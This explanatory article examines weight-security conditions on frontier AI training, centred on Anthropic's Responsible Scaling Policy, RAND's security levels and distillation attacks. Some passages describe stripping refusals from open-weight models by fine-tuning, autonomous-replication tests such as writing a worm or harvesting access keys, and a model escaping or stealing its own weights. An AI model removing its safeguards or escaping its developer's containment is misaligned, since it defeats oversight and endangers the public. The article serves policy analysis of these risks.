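# Weight security as a condition for continuing to train frontier AI models

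## What model weights are and what a security condition on training does

Some AI developers have promised to stop training more capable models if they cannot protect those models from theft. A thief would take the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run or alter the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted such a condition in September 2023, and other developers later wrote their own security clauses.

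Most safety rules for AI concern what customers can do with a finished product. A security condition on training applies while the model is still inside the company, and it can cost the developer much more, because halting a training run leaves chips idle and delays the product.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of training examples so that the network makes slightly fewer errors. The model's abilities come from these adjustments rather than from hand-written instructions, and they are stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the abilities.

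The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is unrefined, and post-training then refines it. One of the main post-training techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Software can often score mathematics and programming tasks, so developers can run this training on a very large scale. According to the report, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time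 of use. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss some of the points at which a model becomes dangerous.

Developers add the chat interface and the filters that block harmful requests only after all this, and then release the result. The filters are separate software, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

Usable copies of a model's weights exist long before its public release. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work and so that staff can see how the model is developing. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that staff can load, question and test. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends tests at set checkpoints during pretraining, whose results can inform a decision to pause. A capable checkpoint may exist for months before the public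 release, during further training, testing and internal use, and it could be stolen at any point in that time.

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reproducing the weights legitimately requires data, chips and expertise, while a thief needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

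The defender has some advantages. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so an attempt to copy them is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. Most staff who use a model don't need to read its full weights, so a company can give them interfaces that allow use but resist copying. But customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, so the company can't keep the weights offline. A leak is also permanent, and RAND counted at least one such leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

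### Theft, leaked methods and distillation

Competitors and spies can get at a model's abilities without touching the weights, and a clause about weight security does little to stop them.

Attackers can learn how a developer trained its model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the loss of techniques and design know-how. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to be overheard in a phone call. A stolen weight file is useful at once, whereas a stolen method is hard to use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who lacks these may do better to sell the method to a richer actor or use it to close one particular gap. The report gives the example of reinforcement learning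 from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. In that respect a method can be worth more than any single set of weights. The two kinds of loss overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

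Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it doesn't require a break-in. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. No weights left Anthropic's servers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

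The defences therefore differ. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory on distillation with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in September 2026. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, its recommendations include detecting suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they receive. These measures control the use of a service, so they do little to protect an unreleased checkpoint, which outsiders cannot query.

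Isolating a model means limiting what it can reach, such as the internet or the company's other computers, during training or testing. This is separate from securing the weights, since a developer can protect them well against theft and still leave a model under test with an open connection to outside networks.

### The four parts of the clause

The UK government's document describes developers setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to particular protections at each one, and preparing to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready. Applied to weight security, this approach requires four things: a capability threshold, a required level of security, a judgement on whether the developer has reached that level, and a consequence if it has not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 14 May 2025, specifies all four.

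A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability set in advance. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies can't observe this ability directly, and the tests they use to estimate it can miss things. Because of this uncertainty, if Anthropic's staff could not show that a model fell well short of the threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic also tested versions without safety training, because it assumed a thief could remove that training. The UK government suggested also setting a lower "buffer" threshold, so that protections are in place before a model reaches the main one.

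No system keeps every attacker out, so a security requirement specifies which attackers it should protect against. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic required its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's name for its numbered sets of safeguards). The standard calls for strong protection against attackers such as criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. RAND's 2024 report similarly grades weight security on five levels, based on the strength of attacker each should stop.

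At Anthropic, staff would set out their evidence in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would make the final decision on whether the company had done enough. They would then tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on such matters, what they had decided. The standard required audits and tests by outside security experts, but the company's own executives still made the decision, and they might have to make it while an expensive training run was on hold. Outsiders could check fairly little. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not of whether the results were good.

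As for the consequence, companies and commentators often speak of a "pause" as if it were one thing. It can mean several, and they do quite different amounts against theft:

- The developer can withhold a model from release, or withdraw one already in use. This limits misuse by customers. It does nothing about a thief, because the weights are still on the same servers.
- It can isolate the existing weights. Anthropic's example was a single-purpose network, cut off from other systems, that met the ASL-3 standard even if the rest of the company did not. The model survives, though presumably fewer people can work with it.
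- It can delete the weights. That removes the target along with everything the company spent on it, and it comes too late if someone has already made a copy. Anthropic kept deletion for the case where no interim protection would do, and expected the case to be rare.
- It can stop a training run that is under way. No stronger checkpoint then comes into existence, but those already saved remain, and they still need protection.
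- It can decline to start the next run. Nothing dangerous gets made, but the developer has to predict what the run would produce before there is a model to test. The UK government's suggestion here was to test earlier or smaller models and see how their dangerous abilities grow with size.

Anthropic's 2025 policy combined several of these. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it, Anthropic would protect or delete that model's weights and would not train any model of comparable or greater ability until the security was in place. If a model in pretraining matched the restricted model's ability, the company would pause the run.

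### Effective compute

To keep that last promise, a developer has to know how capable a partly trained model has become. The amount of computation used is a poor guide, because training methods improve and the same computation produces a more capable model each year. Anthropic therefore used a measure it called effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of computation and improvements in training methods. An increase by a factor of K means the new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with K times the training computation.

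Suppose a new run uses twice the computing power of the last one, and better methods make each unit of computation twice as effective. Effective compute has then risen fourfold (2 × 2), because the old methods would have needed four times the computation to produce a model that performs as well. Anthropic's policy required a full new round of tests for dangerous abilities at a fourfold rise. For the pause, a model in training counted as "comparable" once its effective compute equaled that of the model that needed the stronger security.

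At recent growth rates, effective compute quadruples in about six months. That follows from an estimate by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that better methods contribute about threefold growth a year and computing power fivefold, or roughly fifteenfold together. Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to early 2024 was higher, at about 35-fold a year. It multiplied 4.2 for computing power by 2.8 for methods and 3 for improvements made after pretraining, though it described the last factor as an informal estimate. The measure is also less precise than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on which tasks the developer chooses to measure. Anthropic called the whole question open research and said that it might switch to another metric.

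### Company policies, open to amendment

All of this is company policy. The UK government presented its list of practices as options and required none of them. Twelve companies published or updated similar frameworks in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described AI risk management as largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes beginning to require some practices.

A company that writes its own condition can also change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July of that year, less than three years after the first version. Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judge in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 overhaul was the most significant change up to then. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a change, and the board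 would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had to publish the new text before it took effect. A footnote in that version said that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. If it did lower its requirements, it undertook to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government to regulate.

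## Anthropic's first policy makes weight security a condition for training (September 2023)

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) used "scaling" to mean making models more capable through more computing power or better methods. The company promised to stop scaling whenever it could not protect the resulting models to a set standard.

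The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and is now the independent organisation METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, explained the idea and credited much of the design to Christiano. One of its examples was a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. The developer would need to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the weights. It would keep the model out of use, even among its own staff, if it couldn't control its users. If it couldn't keep thieves out, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

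Anthropic consulted ARC Evals, kept this division, and added the numbered safety levels itself. According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the company's chief executive proposed the levels, wrote several drafts of the policy from scratch, and spent 10–20% of his time on the project for three months.

### Risks from use and risks from possession

Version 1.0 covered only catastrophes directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic divided the risks into deployment risks and containment risks. Deployment risks come from people using a model, including employees who misuse it. Containment risks arise "from merely possessing a powerful AI model". A company takes on containment risks as soon as the model exists, so Anthropic's containment measures would govern when it could start or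 continue a training run.

Anthropic gave two examples of containment risk. A thief could steal a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, or a model could escape by itself while staff are using it. Nearly all the ASL-3 measures addressed the first risk. Anthropic thought a model at that level was unlikely to survive on its own in the outside world, or to get past even simple security and steal its own weights.

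### Security at each level

Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

| Level | Models at this level | Required security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic attackers |
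| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomous abilities | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and costly for states |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 required security that made non-state attackers "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and prevented states from stealing them "without significant expense". Anthropic did not quantify either phrase. It excluded from the non-state category about ten groups with state-level resources or state backing. It would consider defences against those groups, and against states, at higher levels.

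Anthropic decided whether a model belonged at ASL-3 by considering what someone who stole it could make it do. A model qualified if it already had the dangerous ability, or could gain it through further work that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million. That would almost certainly be enough to remove safety training, so safety training did not count in the model's favour. The definition applied at every stage of training, including to a model that had only been pretrained.

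An appendix listed security measures that Anthropic based on RAND's then-unpublished work on securing weights. For ASL-2, the list included security reviews of suppliers, limits on where staff could store copies of the weights, and monitoring for distillation. For ASL-3, it added central storage, with staff using the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Sensitive actions would need more than one person's approval, staff computers would run only approved software, and a dedicated team would attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic also planned to restrict knowledge of its training methods to people who needed it.

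### Tests, the safety buffer and the pause

Anthropic needed some warning before a model in training reached the next level. It promised to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including partway through a run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools that models can use.

Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that only just triggered the tests would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the tests trigger at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below that threshold, at 9.9 units, and the tests don't trigger. The next test comes at four times that amount, 39.6 units, and does trigger. The model's effective compute can then still grow by about half (60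 ÷ 39.6 ≈ 1.5) before the model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic wanted this margin because the tests take time and it planned to keep training while they ran. If a run adds effective compute at a steady rate and takes 40 days to reach the triggering test, the company has about 20 days to get the results. A threefold buffer would be too small because the tests would trigger only at 20 units of effective compute. A test at 19.9 units would show nothing, and the next would come at 79.6, when the model was already dangerous.

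Nobody could measure the buffer directly because no model had reached the dangerous level. The draft test for autonomous replication gives an idea of how rough the buffer was. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer). In another, it had to set up a fake version of Anthropic's own service and collect customers' access keys. The model got ten tries at each task, with about $1,000 of computation per try, and a single success counted as a pass. A model that passed half the tasks reached the test's threshold. Anthropic chose half to create the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting that figure to a factor of six. Ten tries make the test fairly sensitive, though it can still miss some abilities. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would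 pass a given task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

If a test triggered and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would activate it and carry on training. If the security was not ready, it would pause the run and study the model. What it did next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy with the board's approval, and resume.
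- If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether to delete them.

Under a separate rule, if a model already in use turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its current models available to customers during one. In October 2024 it replaced this procedure with more detailed rules on when to isolate weights, delete them or stop training.

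The one-sentence summary of the policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", which by itself would let the company keep training without releasing anything. The detailed procedure was stricter, because it barred Anthropic from resuming a training run without the required containment measures.

### ASL-4 and the emergency exception

Anthropic's 2023 policy left some levels to be defined later. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and the tests for it before first training ASL-3 models, and to do the same at each later step. In practice, if a model triggered the ASL-3 tests during training, Anthropic had to have both ASL-3 security and the ASL-4 definition in place before continuing.

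Anthropic initially guessed that ASL-4 would include models that had become the main source of danger in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and perhaps models whose weights would greatly help a hostile AI programme. Theft would have to be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if many employees and the model itself helped the thieves. That could require rooms built to the standards intelligence agencies use for secret material. The company expected to need new security research and several years of planning, so a developer that began this work only when its models reached ASL-3 might face a very long pause.

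Anthropic also kept an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help prevent the catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments. It would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

ARC Evals had suggested a broader exception, under which a developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptable and had run out of other ways to reduce it, including pressing for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Version 1.0 contained no such provision for ordinary competitors. Under one footnote, Anthropic could lower a model's level if society's defences improved, but not because rival models posed the same danger. Holden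 Karnofsky, who helped ARC Evals present the idea and later joined Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always contained a warning that it might change if other developers made no similar commitments. This reading is generous, because the 2023 clause concerned a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe.

### The UK government's list

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. On 27 October it published its own list of nine practices for comparison. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled the ARC Evals idea. The government accepted that possessing some models might be dangerous even without releasing them, because the developer might fail to keep the weights from a bad actor. It suggested that developers might need security measures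 in place before their own staff used such a model. Before a large training run began, developers could also give the authorities evidence from smaller models that the run would not create unacceptable risks.

Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) records that the company had already sent the government its answers in a letter dated 5 October. In the part on scaling, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt something similar. Amodei told the summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it. ARC Evals had revised its own post on 26 October to make much the same point, after readers worried that it was presenting voluntary policies as good enough.

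### Early criticism and Anthropic's replies

Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Some critics thought ASL-3 security was too weak for the models it was supposed to protect. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), simeon_c, a writer who worked on AI standards, argued that ASL-3 security left a significant chance of theft by Russia or China. Anthropic had not estimated how likely that was or how much harm would follow. The post proposed that independent experts estimate the yearly chance of theft by each of five countries. Anthropic reasoned in the policy that models would first increase the danger from non-state attackers, so stronger defences against states could wait for later levels. But a state that stole the weights might leak them or pass them on, which could give terrorists access to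 the model.

Christiano was more positive. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he named the concrete ASL-3 security goal as one of the most valuable parts of the policy. He also thought outsiders would need proper audits and simulated attacks before they could trust Anthropic's security, and as far as he knew, nobody had yet worked out how to do these.

Readers also disagreed about whether the security appendix was a commitment. In the comments on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), one called the measures "merely aspirational" because the appendix described what "labs should" do and gave no dates. Another replied that there was a deadline, since the measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained ASL-3 models. The policy's main text supports the second reader on ASL-3, but the first had better evidence on ASL-2,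 the level that already applied. The ASL-2 list mentioned bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws), and the first reader pointed out that Anthropic had no such programme.

Someone else asked what would happen if a model already in wide use turned out to belong at a higher level. An Anthropic employee thought this was unlikely. The company had set its thresholds low enough that the first models to trigger the ASL-3 tests should not pose serious risks without better fine-tuning or software tools, and it would check again every three months.

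Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the clause would ever stop a training run. He saw the security requirements as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose to spend the money. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, replied that training would have to wait if the models got ahead of the security work. Habryka set up a prediction market, which he and Hubinger would settle by agreement, on whether the requirements would delay Anthropic's development of stronger models by a month or more. Traders put the chance at 35% at one point and 11% at another.

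Both men could be right, since a company that finishes its security work early never has to pause. Anthropic presented the scheme the same way in its announcement, saying that the threat of a pause gave it a reason to solve safety problems quickly, because solving them would let it continue scaling. By Amodei's account, the clause was already affecting the company's spending in 2023. He told the summit that the security team, among others, had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models in time.

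Anthropic's ability to change the policy was a harder problem. A later comment in the same LessWrong thread argued that the policy did not strictly require Anthropic to pause until safeguards were sufficient, because it could lower the requirements instead. The policy was especially open-ended about ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised to define without saying how strict the definition would be. One participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) described the policy as "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

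As under the 2025 version, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. Christiano thought this arrangement was much better than nothing but wanted effective independent oversight. He and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, were two of the Trust's first five trustees.

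## Why the condition applies during training and not only at release

The argument for applying the condition during training is that security has to be in place before a capable model exists. Release rules protect against misuse by the model's users, but a thief can take the model months before release, as soon as training has produced a capable checkpoint. The stolen copy comes without the developer's filters and account bans, and the thief can train away its refusals. The developer can't recall a stolen copy as it could a released product. Strong security also takes longer to build than a model takes to train, so a developer can't wait until the model is finished to start on it.

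There is good evidence that a model's refusals are easy to remove and that leaks are permanent. The argument about time applies mainly to defences against the most capable attackers. The case for the condition also depends heavily on how much a thief would gain over what anyone can already download.

### Theft before release

RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect weights: the systems that train the model, the systems researchers use to study and adjust it, the company's own internal use, the public service, and the computers of outside organisations that run their own copy. Delaying a release removes only the last two. RAND also warns that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, however good the security is elsewhere.

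Attackers don't need a released product to get in. The breach at LastPass, a password manager company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 2% chance each month of stealing a model's weights. Over six months of further training, testing and internal use, the chance of theft is about 11% (1 − 0.98⁶), and a rule that applies only at release does nothing to reduce it. The real monthly risk is probably lower before release than after, since a public service puts the weights on more servers and keeps those servers online.

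Biology laboratories follow the same reasoning when they install containment before bringing in a dangerous virus. But a laboratory knows which virus it is getting, whereas an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it has made. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that its higher safety levels described systems nobody had built. Because of this uncertainty, its condition relied on warning tests during training. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training began, but only to inform its executives and board, and the forecasts didn't bind the company to anything.

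### What a thief gets

Most measures that stop customers from misusing a model operate on the developer's computers. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic's 2023 policy called for software that detects dangerous requests, at least 30 days of records, and quick fixes whenever someone found a way around the safeguards. None of these measures works on a copy that runs somewhere else. Anthropic thought a model at this level might be unable to pass its misuse tests if the weights were public.

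Training builds refusals into the weights, so a thief gets them too, but they are easy to remove. OpenAI demonstrated this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). Someone who steals weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads them, so the results also apply to theft.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) continued the larger gpt-oss model's reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its abilities on general benchmarks. The team started from a near-final checkpoint, so a thief would not need the released version to do the same.

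They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In biology, they trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long written questions, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model beat the human experts. It still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. It also scored below OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be under its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

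So the retraining unlocked and sharpened abilities that the model mostly had already, and did not turn a moderately capable model into a highly dangerous one. For a security rule, the stolen model's underlying ability therefore matters most, and how it behaved before the theft hardly matters.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's best training methods. Few thieves could match those resources, but removing refusals alone takes much less. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that further training on 1,000 harmless examples is enough, so the thief doesn't need dangerous material. Its tests included the smaller gpt-oss model and even smaller ones. The same procedure on a leading model would need more hardware, but anyone able to run such a model already has some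 of it.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but mild filtering made little difference for gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it pretrained the model. On biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that cut. Stricter filtering might do more.

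The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models in a form close to what a thief would have. It switches off their cyber safeguards and lets them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network so far, with stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. In April 2026, AISI had reported the first success on a much easier test, a small and weakly defended company network.

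### Leaks and thefts on record

Both leaks that RAND counted started with people who had received a copy legitimately. Meta had sent the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023 someone posted them on the forum 4chan. An employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers put a compressed copy of a Mistral model online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

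In other cases thieves took AI secrets but no weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied discussions about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. The public learned of the breach from press reports in July 2024. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

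None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights from the developer's own servers, and none involved a checkpoint still in training, which leaves a gap in the evidence for a condition on training. The cases also give more reason to worry about trusted insiders and partners than about break-ins.

However, the public record probably misses some thefts. The intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year, and a spy who copies weights has good reason to hide it. State-level attackers have stolen secrets from technology companies before. RAND cites Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing messages to access the trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies.

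### Why theft is permanent

If a model running on a developer's own servers turns out to be more dangerous than tests suggested, the developer can tighten the filters, close accounts or switch the model off. It can do none of these things with a stolen copy. Wallace and colleagues noted a similar lack of meaningful remedies once a developer has published weights.

A stolen model can also become more dangerous after the theft, because people keep improving fine-tuning methods and the tools models can use. Anthropic gave this as a reason for caution in 2023, citing a small risk that later improvements would let a stolen ASL-3 model survive and spread on its own. A developer can still act if it discovers this about a model on its own servers.

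The thief's advantage does not last, because software companies fix the flaws the model can exploit and other developers publish models that are just as good. The original developer permanently loses control of the copy, but most of the harm probably comes in the first months after the theft, while the stolen model is still better than what everyone else has.

A release can't be fully reversed either. Customers keep the answers they have received, and a competitor that has distilled the model keeps the distilled version. But neither has the model itself, as a thief would, so theft is much worse.

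### How long security takes

RAND found that some of the measures in its strictest security category may take years to put in place, so a company that waits until a test shows that a model needs them may be too late. That category should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and in 2024 RAND considered it impossible to achieve. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in the chip's memory while a program uses it, but the technology wasn't ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

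Pretraining takes weeks or months, and new models come out faster than that might suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives release dates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 that are 84 days apart. A release interval is not the length of a training run, since a developer can improve an existing model without starting again. But a two-year security project would span nearly nine such intervals.

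The gap is much smaller for defences against criminals and other non-state attackers. Central storage of the weights, restricted access and two-person approval are established practices, and a company that starts early can have them ready in time, so for these the condition works as a deadline. For security against the most capable states, a developer might have to stop training for years, unless it began work on that security long before its models needed it. RAND similarly advises starting the slowest measures while still working on the easier ones.

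### Weights that already exist

Pausing training limits what a thief can steal from a company later, since each further week of training would produce a more capable checkpoint that the company couldn't protect. A pause doesn't make the checkpoints the company has already saved any harder to steal, so those need separate action, such as the lockdown in Anthropic's first policy.

How much the objection matters depends on how early the tests trigger. If they trigger while the model is still well below the dangerous level, the saved checkpoints are fairly harmless and a pause prevents most of the danger. If they trigger late, the dangerous model already exists. The company then reduces the risk far more by isolating or deleting the weights than by stopping the run, though it would be odd to keep training stronger models in the meantime.

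### The thief's computers

Weights are useless without chips to run them on, and serving a leading model to many people at once takes a lot of chips. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips and couldn't match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that is not yet public and offers better performance for its price than anything on the market. A checkpoint stolen before release could be such a model.

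Most dangerous uses also need far fewer tokens than a commercial service. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $500 would buy 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is far more than a group would need for advice on making a weapon. Current models can use many tokens on a single task, but cyberattacks can still be cheap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

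A shortage of chips does limit a thief who wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to speed up a rival AI programme. Only states and large companies could run that many. So the objection about chips is strong for large-scale uses by poorer thieves, but weak for the weapons and hacking risks that the first security conditions were mainly meant to address.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

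A thief gains less from stealing a model if a nearly equal one is available for free. Raschka measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's overall score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

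The gap between open-weight and closed models looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI tested two slightly older open-weight models and estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because public questions end up in training data.

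All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that have already been released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a model for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another three months to catch up, a thief who steals it at the start is six months ahead of open-weight models. The speed at which open-weight models catch up therefore weakens the case for protecting old models much more than the case for protecting models in training.

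A few months can matter a great deal. The attacks on Firefox show that criminals can already do damage with a model they can download for free, but on AISI's hardest network, one OpenAI model failed every time and its successors succeeded every time. Defenders need those months too. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026 and a growing effort to patch them, which he expected to take a long time.

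This dispute stems from a choice about what to compare a model with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models that attackers already had, found that it added little to the danger, and counted that in favour of release. In its first policy, Anthropic refused to include other companies' models in the comparison because it feared a "race to the bottom".

OpenAI's method gives a better estimate of the harm from a single theft, because a thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. But the method works badly if every developer uses it, since each could cite the others' models while the overall danger grew. A thief could also publish a stolen model, which would immediately close the open-weight gap.

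### Rivals that keep training

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind. Its competitors could build the same dangerous model a little later, possibly with weaker security, and the developer that paused would have less money and less influence over what happens next.

In late 2026 the leading companies were so close that any of them could lose its position by pausing for a few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index that October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If open-weight developers kept up their pace, a leading company that paused for three months could also lose most of the lead over them that Raschka measured.

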